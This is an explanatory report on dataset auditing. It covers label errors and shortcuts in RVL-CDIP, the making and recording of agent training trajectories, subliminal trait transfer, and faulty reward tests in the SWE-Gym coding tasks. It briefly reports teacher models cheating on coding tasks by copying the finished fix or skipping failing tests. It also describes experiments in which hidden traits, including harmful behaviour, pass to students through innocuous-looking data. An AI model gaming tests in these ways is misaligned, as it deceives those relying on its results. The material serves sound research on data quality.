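The team judged 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. About 5.2% of all pages belonged in none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted several. The error rate varied from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Of the letters that the team moved to another category, 84% were really memos.

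The full review also tests how well a sample estimates the error rate. An earlier study by the same group checked 16,000 training pages and estimated the rate at 9.8%, including pages with several valid labels. The full review of the training pages found 10.45%, a larger difference than chance should produce. Larson and Leach think people notice more borderline cases and patterns when they read a whole category, though their own growing familiarity with the data may also have contributed. A difference of less than one percentage point would still be small enough for most purposes, and the sample required only a twenty-fifth of the reading.

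### Searching for near-duplicates

Common tools for finding duplicate images compare a short fingerprint of each image. They work poorly on scans because two scans of the same page can differ in noise and angle. Larson and Leach used a slower, two-stage method. First, a model converted every page into a list of numbers representing its appearance, and a program found the ten most similar training pages for each test page. Then other programs compared the details of the images and the text, and a pair had to pass both checks.

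Larson and Leach judged 1,472 pairs by hand to set the cutoffs. At the chosen settings, the method accepted only real matches but missed 17% of them. The true share of test pages with a near-duplicate is therefore probably higher than the measured 35.2%. The measured share was 82.2% for product specifications and 2.0% for file folders.

Larson and Leach counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even if people had filled them in differently, arguing that a page's layout largely determines its category. A stricter definition would give a lower rate of near-duplicates.

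The share was almost the same in the validation set, at 35.4%, so the duplicates are spread throughout the collection. Shuffling the pages into new training and test sets would not help unless someone first removed the duplicates or kept each group of duplicates in the same set.

### Testing for misleading cues

About 92% of the pages have an identification code. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, perhaps because the companies filed them together. Of the codes on handwritten pages, 99.9% start with a 5. Larson and Leach trained a simple classifier on features of the codes, including their position, their first characters and the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. It classified 69% of test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing.

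That shows the codes are informative. To test whether other models use them, Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages and ran existing models again. Seven image models that had trained on the original pages lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Donut, a public model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Most of the tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did slightly better without the codes, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder in general.

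An auditor who runs such a test should confirm that the model received the changed data. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to test two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, by changing the format of their questions. The program that built the prompts ignored every change, so an unchanged score would have proved nothing.

### Finding personal data

Software could not reliably find the personal data in RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach tried four commercial and open-source detectors on pages that people had already checked. The detectors found between 70% and 97% of the pages with US Social Security numbers. Seven of the eleven kinds of information the team wanted to find, such as place of birth and home address, were not covered by any of the detectors.

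A team of nine people marked the data by hand. They found 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth, among other details. The researchers replaced most of these with invented values in a matching typeface. In a test on 445 resumes, the replacements did not change any of a classifier's answers.

The original files are still online in many places. Larson and Leach released the cleaned pages but not the locations of what they had replaced, because readers could use those locations to find the real numbers in the old copies.

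### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach used the full review to measure how well confident learning works. They applied the method to the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models. Depending on the model, it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had marked as wrong or unsure. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, while the reviewers had marked 11.8% as wrong or unsure.

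The method works well for scattered mistakes but, like the engineer's check of laser scans, misses consistent ones. Thousands of memos in the training set are labelled "letter", so a model learns to classify such pages as letters. Its prediction for another mislabelled memo then matches the wrong label, and the method doesn't flag it. In the letter category, 30.7% of the test labels were wrong or unsure, and the method caught about one in eight of them. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models by the original labels, caught the fewest overall.

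Near-duplicates may have made this worse. Of the test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, 48% had a near-duplicate in the training set, and many of those duplicates may have had the same wrong label.

Still, 40% to 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or uncertain, so a reviewer with little time would find errors several times faster by checking those labels than by reading at random. A short list of flags is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, though, especially if nobody defined its categories.

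### Scoring the models again

Correcting only the test labels had little effect on the best models' scores. LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% on the original test set and 94.6% with corrected labels. On the pages whose category had changed, it still gave the old label 76% of the time. After retraining on corrected labels, it scored 97.5%.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the record accuracy of 98.8%. The predictions of a model with that score differ from only about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The reviewers found 4,317 faulty labels, so the model must have reproduced at least 3,800 of them.

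Larson and Leach then measured the effect of each repair separately and of all three together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Corrected labels | No codes | No near-duplicates in the test set | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| BERT (text) | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
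| LayoutLM (text and layout) | +3.3 | −0.8 | −2.4 | +0.1 | +1.8 |

A reader can't correct a published score by adding and subtracting the effect of each defect, because the defects overlap. Among test pages without a near-duplicate in training, 13.1% had wrong or unsure labels, compared with 9.4% of pages with one. Removing the near-duplicates therefore leaves a test set with a higher share of bad labels, which causes some of the drop in accuracy. The models also used the codes mainly to reproduce labels that the page didn't support, so once the labels are right, removing the codes lowers accuracy very little.

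Published scores on RVL-CDIP are also hard to compare because the dataset contains only images, so anyone who tests a text model has to choose software to extract the words. Switching from a free program to a commercial one raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive versions of LayoutLM had differed by less than one point.

### What the audit cost and where it is uncertain

The label review took seven people about two years, and Larson and Leach conclude that such reviews can't be routine for most benchmarks. Other parts of an audit take much less work. A team can check 865 labels in a few days, and finding near-duplicates is mostly automated. Writing the criteria and removing duplicates while building the dataset would have taken even less work.

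The researchers state several limits. They wrote the criteria themselves, and another team might distinguish letters from memos differently, which would change the 10.5%. By their criteria, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the project leader rechecked only some of the labels marked as right. Erasing a code leaves a white patch whose position may still reveal the category. Three of the retrained models had also been trained earlier on the tobacco archive, including the test pages, though without the RVL-CDIP labels. The researchers did not measure how much this helped.

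### Correct it or retire it?

Larson and Leach recommend correcting RVL-CDIP because no other shared test of its size exists for this task. If researchers abandoned it, each team would choose its own data, and nobody could compare the results. A corrected version also preserves the value of earlier work. *Hard or Mislabeled?* recommends that the maintainers of benchmarks built from model failures publish corrected answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes one such effort, HLE-Verified, which revises a difficult exam for language models and separates its questions into verified, revised and uncertain.

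Comparability is a weaker argument than it seems. Old scores can be updated for the corrected version only by rerunning the old models, and only five of the 34 papers had released a trained classifier. Outsiders cannot test the models with the three highest scores. A corrected RVL-CDIP is therefore in effect a new benchmark for most of the ranking.

The case for retiring a dataset is strongest when the problem is what it covers. Relabelling a collection of tobacco-company files from before 2006 won't make it represent modern electronic invoices. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that people keep flawed benchmarks for bad reasons. Developers may like a test on which their models do well, and a new one interrupts the comparison with earlier results. A corrected edition can prolong the use of an outdated test by making it look respectable.

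San Joaquin and colleagues suggest correcting a benchmark if its label errors are few and fixable, and retiring the affected part or the whole benchmark if they are extensive. They set no numerical limit. One of their examples is MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. An earlier audit found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, but estimated an error rate of only 6.5% overall. Dropping virology would lose little and remove the worst part. Similarly, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates agent rankings without the faulty tasks.

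Partial retirement is harder for RVL-CDIP because its defects affect different categories. Letters have the least accurate labels. Resumes have the most accurate labels, but they contain the most personal data, and 58% of those in the test set have a near-duplicate in the training set. Handwritten pages have few near-duplicates, but their codes reveal their category.

Researchers should probably use the corrected version of RVL-CDIP for now, always with a second test on documents from elsewhere, while someone builds a replacement. Larson and Leach point out that the replacement could be much smaller, since a test set only has to be large enough to tell models apart reliably. Researchers should stop using the original version in any case, because its personal data serves no research purpose. By contrast, people may have no right to keep using any version of a dataset that its makers withdraw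 on legal grounds, such as LAION-5B.

Whatever the maintainers decide, they have to tell users, or people will keep using the old version, as they did with the Duke footage. San Joaquin and colleagues want a retirement notice to name alternatives and explain how to read old results. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) adds a check at publication, where authors confirm they haven't used a retired version.

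## Making and recording training data for AI agents

An agent's trajectory is much harder to check afterwards than a scanned page, which Larson and Leach could look at again to settle whether it was a letter. Whether a command was sensible depends on which programs the machine had at the time, what the earlier commands printed and what instructions the model had. If the makers didn't save that information, nobody can repeat the attempt.

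### How agent data is made

Most projects follow six steps:

1. Collect tasks, or have a model write them. Software tasks often come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository.
2. Build an environment for each task, usually as a container image, a package that holds an operating system with the right programs and files.
3. Run one or more teacher models on the tasks.
4. Score each attempt with a verifier, such as a set of tests.
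5. Filter out attempts that failed, broke the required format or contain private data.
6. Train a new model to imitate the remaining trajectories, or use the tasks and the verifier for reinforcement learning.

The teacher model needs a program around it, often called a harness, that controls what the model sees, runs the commands it proposes and returns the results. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) defines an agent as the model and this program together. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples.

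A label on a sentence depends mainly on the text, the criteria and the annotator. A trajectory also depends on software versions, because an update to one package can make a working command fail, and on tool outputs, which change from day to day if the tool is a web search. It also depends on the settings of the agent program. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open 7-billion-parameter model, the program stopped any terminal command after 180 seconds and cut its output to 12,000 characters. A teacher that never saw the end of an error message may have made a mistake that would look careless to anyone reading the full output.

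What a team can save depends on where in the system it records the data. *AgentWorld* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs between an agent program and its model and collects trajectories from the text they exchange. This works with closed agent programs, but it misses anything that doesn't appear in that text, such as a file change made by a command that prints nothing.

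### From two million trajectories to 1.1 million

*No Second Run* (2026), a November report on pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model, gives counts for a very large agent pipeline:

| Stage | Number | Compared with the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 260,000 | |
| Tasks that run | 220,000 | 85% |
| Trajectories | About 2 million | Nine per task, one for each agent program |
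| Trajectories kept after verification | 1.1 million | 55% |

The kept trajectories average about 91,000 tokens and total more than 100 billion. The team used small and medium-sized open-weight teacher models, and AI agents did much of the work of building tasks and checking results. Some copied environments lacked settings that the original repository supplied automatically, so attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the code.

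The roughly 900,000 discarded trajectories could reveal problems that the kept ones can't. If all nine attempts at a task failed, the task may be too hard or broken. If attempts failed under only one agent program, that program may be at fault. The discarded attempts could also show how often teachers cheated. The team looked for shortcuts such as downloading the finished fix, recovering it from the repository's history or skipping the tests that failed. Cheating can also make a broken task look solvable.

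Filtering by success also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose teachers succeed in eight of nine attempts at each easy task and two of nine at each hard one. If the collection has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, 80% of the kept trajectories would be for easy tasks. The overall average of five kept trajectories per task doesn't show whether this happened.

The team has announced plans to release the base model and its data for light fine-tuning, about 6 billion tokens. It didn't mention the discarded trajectories or the full set of 1.1 million. Even the verified data may have gone largely unused in this run, because agent data makes up 15% of the planned final stage of about 200 billion tokens, or roughly 30 billion.

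*ZGCM-1* gives more detail about what its filters removed. One collection began with 318,115 software trajectories that the team could not check by running the code. The first filter removed 35,259 for private file paths, 1,361 for text that looked like passwords or keys, and 258 for unfinished endings. After two more checks, the team scored the remaining 277,298 and kept the best 30,000, with no more than 800 from any repository.

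Other projects keep failed attempts because they are useful. For a later experiment, the ZGCM-1 team saved 22,309 terminal trajectories, including 6,561 failures with their outcomes marked. *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to analyze failed trajectories from a set of development tasks and rewrite the filtering code to address them. After three rounds, average scores were higher than with earlier curation methods, by 3.2 points on data labelled by people and 2.7 points on data from real users.

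### What controlled comparisons show

The choices that makers often leave out of the record can have large effects. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, ran more than 100 experiments on them. In most, they built a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, changed one choice, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested it three times on each task. The table shows the share of tasks solved in two of their tests, a set of 100 software repairs and a set of 89 jobs at a computer terminal:

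| Choice | Option | Software repairs | Terminal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | SWE-smith, ranked first of 95 | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| | AgentTuning-OS, ranked last | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Teacher | GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Task filter | Tasks with the longest GPT-5 answers | 22.7% | 10.1% |
| | Random tasks | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Trajectory filter, with equal numbers of tokens | At least five turns | 24.7% | 10.9% |
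| | Random trajectories | 19.3% | 7.1% |

The task source mattered most, and the best source depended on the test. Questions from SuperUser, a computing help forum, gave the highest terminal score, 10.9%, but only 13.3% on software repairs. Combining the top four sources worked better overall than using the top one alone.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five teachers on these tests, but its trajectories trained the weakest student. The researchers don't establish why. One possible reason is that some companies hide part of their models' reasoning, which leaves less for a student to imitate. *ZGCM-1* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 showed its reasoning on only some turns, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 showed it on all of them. The order of the better teachers is uncertain, because GLM-4.7 came first on the researchers' standardized scores but Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher plain average.

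The researchers chose tasks with long GPT-5 answers because long answers suggest difficulty. But tasks with the shortest answers also beat random ones, by a smaller margin, which weakens the evidence that difficulty explains the gain. The evidence for choosing longer trajectories is stronger. Longer trajectories contain more text to learn from, but they still did better when the researchers repeated the comparison with about 145 million tokens on each side.

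A source good for imitation may be poor for reinforcement learning. SWE-smith ranked first of 95 sources for imitation but sixth of eight for reinforcement learning. A collection of short programming problems called pymethods2test ranked 85th for imitation but first for reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model had already trained on SWE-smith trajectories before reinforcement learning began, so it may have had less left to learn from that source.

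Having a model rewrite the tasks did not reliably help at 10,000 trajectories. For larger datasets, the researchers first collected more attempts at the same tasks, but scores levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories, and rewriting then did help. One source had only 997 different questions about a cryptocurrency, which the model rewrote into more than 21,000 versions. A dataset's documentation should therefore give the number of original tasks as well as the number of trajectories.

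Raoof and colleagues used the findings to build a dataset of 100,000 trajectories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 44.8% across seven tests, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model with open data. All their imitation experiments started from models in the Qwen3 family, so other models might benefit from different choices.

Filtering training data can raise a model's average test score but weaken particular skills. The ZGCM-1 team compared three versions of its general fine-tuning data. Removing 45% of the examples raised the average score on six tests from 67.8 to 68.8 but lowered the score on one programming test from 73.8 to 67.6.

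### Format and missing context

An agent's training data also has to use the same format that the agent will meet in use, including the instructions, tool definitions, tool-call syntax, placement of results and form of the final answer. *ZGCM-1* reports that mismatches "substantially degrade" an agent's performance, but gives no figure. Its own model was weak at software work, solving 2 of 50 repair tasks and 2 of 89 terminal jobs in the best audited runs, although it did much better at web research.

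*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) measures a related problem in robotics, where a teacher's answers relied on memories that the student would not have. It compares two remedies on a 9-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's actions. Before training, the model succeeded in 18.1% of attempts. Leaving the affected answers out of training raised this to 55.2%, while rewriting them and keeping the rewrites that a judge accepted raised it to 64.6%. The dataset with rewritten answers was larger, with 40,047 training turns against 27,110. At a similar number of training steps the gap was smaller, 60.2% against 55.2%, and the comparison can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of covering more turns. Both remedies require a record of what the teacher could see at each turn.

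### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn things from its teacher that no reader can find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in a 2025 paper. They told a model in its instructions that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a model without the instruction did not have this effect.

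The researchers also passed on harmful behaviour this way, and they used code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added politicians, actors and chess moves. Each student trained on 10,000 examples, and a control student trained on examples from a teacher without the preference. In the most striking case, a Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

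The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Chess moves carried preferences less strongly than numbers did. For a few animals, including elephants, the Qwen student became less likely to choose the teacher's favourite. A simple classifier could barely tell numbers written under a preference from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An auditor who inspected the numbers this way would probably have found nothing.

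*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of weights added to a model and leaving the original ones unchanged. In the paper's tests, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one test, the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. The researchers could not check whether their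 explanation covers the original GPT experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Other work makes the effect harder to dismiss entirely. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures, which numbers had mostly failed to do. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can acquire a trait related to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait alone can miss the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a possible way to prevent transfer. It traces the trait to a direction in the model's internal activity, and removing that direction from the training data stopped the transfer.

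None of these experiments used long agent trajectories. Raoof and colleagues trained all of their model's weights, and Nief and colleagues found no transfer in that setting, so the risk in their case may be small. But a developer who later learns that a teacher has a harmful trait can find the affected data only if the record names the teacher. The record should also include the teacher's instructions, because they were the source of the trait in most of the experiments.

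### Terms on using a model's outputs

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the owner of the original model may forbid it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Licences for open-weight models vary. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its outputs to improve other language models. The licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this, but required developers who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

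These terms have led to public disputes. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies that object to distillation argue that it lets others benefit from their research and can produce capable models without the original safeguards. Critics reply that these companies trained on other people's writing without asking. Copyright may not help the companies much, since US law generally doesn't protect machine-written text without enough human authorship. They therefore rely largely on contracts, which may not bind someone who only downloads the data.

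People who use a collection of model-written agent trajectories need to know which model wrote each one and which terms applied at the time. Without that information, a company whose lawyers object to one teacher model would have to discard the whole collection. This issue comes up often with agent datasets. The ZGCM-1 team names Claude Opus 4.6 as one of two teachers for its saved terminal trajectories. The real-user data in the *CURATEEVO* experiments came from three public collections, two of which have "Claude" in their names.

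### A record for one trajectory

A minimal record for a trajectory could have ten fields. The example is invented and concerns a program that prints tide times:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Attempt 7 of 9 at task 20318 |
| Task source and licence | Pull request 418 in the "tidetable" repository, BSD licence; a model rewrote the description |
| Environment image | Content hash 9c1f40e2; Python 3.12; internet access off |
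| Agent program | "Deckhand" 2.3.1, with links to its tool definitions and settings |
| Teacher and version | "Heron-70B", release of 4 March 2026, with a link to its full instructions |
| Terms on outputs | Licence allows training other models; checked 2 May 2026 |
| Verifier version | Test script 3, with 14 tests |
| Score | Passed all 14 tests |
| Filter decisions | Filter code 1.8; passed the five-turn minimum with 23 turns; flagged for reading the repository's history; a reviewer found no copied fix and kept it |
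| Personal data | A contributor's email address replaced in two tool outputs |

If someone later finds a mistake in test script 3, the team can find every trajectory that the script scored, start the same environment and run the corrected tests on the saved code changes. Without a recorded verifier version, the team would have to recheck the whole dataset. The filter code needs a version number for the same reason, particularly if a model keeps rewriting it, as in *CURATEEVO*.

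The record is short compared with the 91,000 tokens of an average trajectory in *No Second Run*. Many entries are the same for thousands of attempts, so a team can store them once and link to them. The environment image takes far more space, but if the team deletes it and keeps only a hash, the hash won't help anyone repeat the attempt.

Open projects already provide some of these fields. *OpenThoughts-Agent* names the task sources, teacher, agent program and length rule for its final dataset, and the team has released the data and the pipeline. A single entry for the teacher is enough because the same model produced all the trajectories. For its terminal trajectories, the ZGCM-1 team kept a file that links each run to its task, collection method and verifier result. The records in *AgentWorld* give the task, the attempt, the order of the steps, the rewards and the version of the model being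 trained. Neither the ZGCM-1 nor the *AgentWorld* list of fields includes the task's licence or the terms on the teacher's outputs.

Describing a dataset only as a whole works least well for a collection like the one in *No Second Run*, which combines nine agent programs with several teacher models. The report names all nine programs but says only that the teachers included DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-OSS. If the team ever releases the trajectories, users will need the teacher's name and version on every row.

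## Checking that agent training tasks reward the right behaviour

A trajectory's record can identify the test script that scored it, but the script may be wrong. In reinforcement learning, the score acts as the label because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Most of the evidence on how often these labels are wrong comes from coding tasks, where anyone with the environment can rerun the tests.

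### How developers make a coding task

Developers build most coding tasks from finished work on GitHub, where someone reports a problem in an issue and a programmer fixes it in a pull request that also adds tests. The developer restores the repository to its state just before the fix and gives the agent the issue as its instructions. The programmer's code becomes the reference fix, and the tests are hidden from the agent. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's changes, while others already pass and must keep passing. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

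Before admitting a task to a collection, the developer checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. This shows that the reward can be earned, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix or reject wrong answers other than the unchanged code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, describes a pipeline in which an AI agent repairs the tests until they fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. The team acknowledges that tests can meet both conditions and still not match the instructions.

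The tests can therefore reject correct patches (proposed code changes) or accept incorrect ones. In one task, a user of moto, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services, reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, although Amazon's service raises one. The hidden test requires both the right type of error and an exact error message, which the report doesn't give. A patch that raises the right error with different wording is correct but receives no reward, so it is a false negative. A 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at this task, but succeeded in seven after researchers added the message to the report.

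A task from pandas, a data-analysis library, has the opposite fault. One patch passed every hidden test but ignored an existing option called "into". A script that used the option gave the same output with the old code and the reference fix, but a different output with the patch. The patch had broken existing behaviour, so its reward was a false positive. Five of the six different patches that passed this task's tests were wrong. Both examples come from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

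### How a wrong reward reaches the model

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. The result is called the advantage. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight rewards are equal, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

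Suppose one attempt in eight passes. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The passing attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. If the tests rejected a correct fix, it gets −0.38 just like the wrong ones. The penalty is much larger when most of the group passes:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a passing attempt | Advantage of a failing attempt |
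|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 of 8 | No update | No update |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The issue in another moto task is a request for one listing command to return its results in pages, but a hidden test also requires this of a second command that isn't in the request. In two training runs, the model made 40 attempts at the task in five groups of eight. Thirty attempts failed only the test of the second command. Only one attempt changed that command, and it was the only one to earn a reward. The model therefore learned nothing from four of the groups, and the fifth trained it to do more than was requested.

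Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that ordinary GRPO gives the least weight to tasks the model solves half the time, and more weight as the solve rate approaches 0% or 100%. Tests that reject correct fixes are most common among tasks the model seldom solves, so the division probably amplifies their effect. Without the division, a lone passing attempt in a group of eight gets +0.875 and the others get −0.125, which pushes the model in the same direction but less strongly. The training runs in the SWE-Gym audit used Dr. GRPO.

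False positives may do more lasting damage than false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a sound verifier. When the verifier accepted answers that were slightly wrong, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. With another kind of false positive, accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would follow. Arithmetic problems have one right answer that is easy to check perfectly, so these experiments can't show how often real coding tests cause such failures.

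### The SWE-Gym audit

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed study of real tasks. It covers SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents. After removing duplicates and tasks that didn't run or had unusable descriptions, they judged the hidden tests for 2,001 tasks.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each check in the tests that a fix must newly pass against the issue and the repository. They didn't see how often any model had solved the task. If either model suspected that a correct fix could fail a check, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as faulty only if such a fix failed the tests and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. In 374 tasks, mostly ones where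 the models disagreed or were unsure in their ratings, each model reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half the verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

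The researchers also measured difficulty by having Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, attempt each task eight times. In a training set of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a faulty test of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The contrast was similar for SWE-Gym tasks that human annotators had labelled in a separate project, at 61% against 21%. *The Verification Horizon* also found that low-quality tasks were much more common among those its model never solved. Developers therefore can't assume that a task with a zero pass rate is hard.

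The researchers repaired faulty tasks where they could by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all their checks. The model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight on repaired tasks, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed level when measured again. This supports the verdicts that the tasks were faulty, but some repairs may also have made the task easier. One repair had to name the function that the test calls, which told the agent where the fix belonged.

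To look for false positives, the researchers collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour. By this rule, 26% were wrong. Another 37% were unresolved, either because the models didn't agree that they were correct or because no script proved them wrong. The share of wrong patches was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, so pass rates are little help in finding them.

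### What better labels did for training

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The original and audited sets had nearly the same average difficulty and shared 314 tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used tests of coding agents:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
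|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. On each benchmark alone, some runs with original tasks beat some with audited tasks, but averaged over both, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs. If the two sets of tasks were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

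The comparison may understate the benefit of an audit, because the original set was cleaner than SWE-Gym as released. The original set already excluded issues that a model had rated too vague, and only 15% of its tasks were never solved, compared with 54% in the pool it was drawn from.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks did not help

Developers often drop tasks that their model never solves, but this filter misses the faulty tasks that affect training most. In the original set, 142 tasks had tests that reject correct fixes. The filter would remove the 57 that the model never solved and keep the 85 that it sometimes solved. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt fails, so the 57 tasks had hardly affected the model. They supplied 0.9% of the groups that produced an update, while the other 85 supplied 19.5%.

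For 20 of these tasks, the researchers could switch off every disputed check and run the remaining tests on the saved patches. When they did, 30% of the attempts that had earned nothing passed. In another task, the issue described a warning that pandas should give users about an outdated way of passing in data, and a hidden test required the original programmer's exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and earned a reward, while four others failed only because of their wording.

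Replacing the never-solved tasks saved computing, since the share of groups with no successes fell from 20.7% to 8.3%. It may also have raised scores slightly. Training on the filtered set produced a smaller average gain than training on the original set only because one of its three runs did badly on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain over the untrained model would have been 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set and 3.9 for the audited one.

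The researchers can't say exactly why the audited set did better. The gain could come from having fewer misleading rewards, or from keeping never-solved tasks that the model could learn to solve. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups that produced an update, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set.

### Why added tests made no detectable difference

For the last training set, the researchers turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests. Held-out scores fell by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The three runs on SWE-bench Pro ranged from 54.9 to 61.6, so a real gain of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

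The new tests also covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample. The researchers kept a new test only if it accepted every passing patch they had not classed as wrong, and only if there was at least one such patch besides the reference fix. This rule guards against new false negatives, but it left 81 tasks with known false positives unchanged, most often because the reference fix was the only correct patch that passed.

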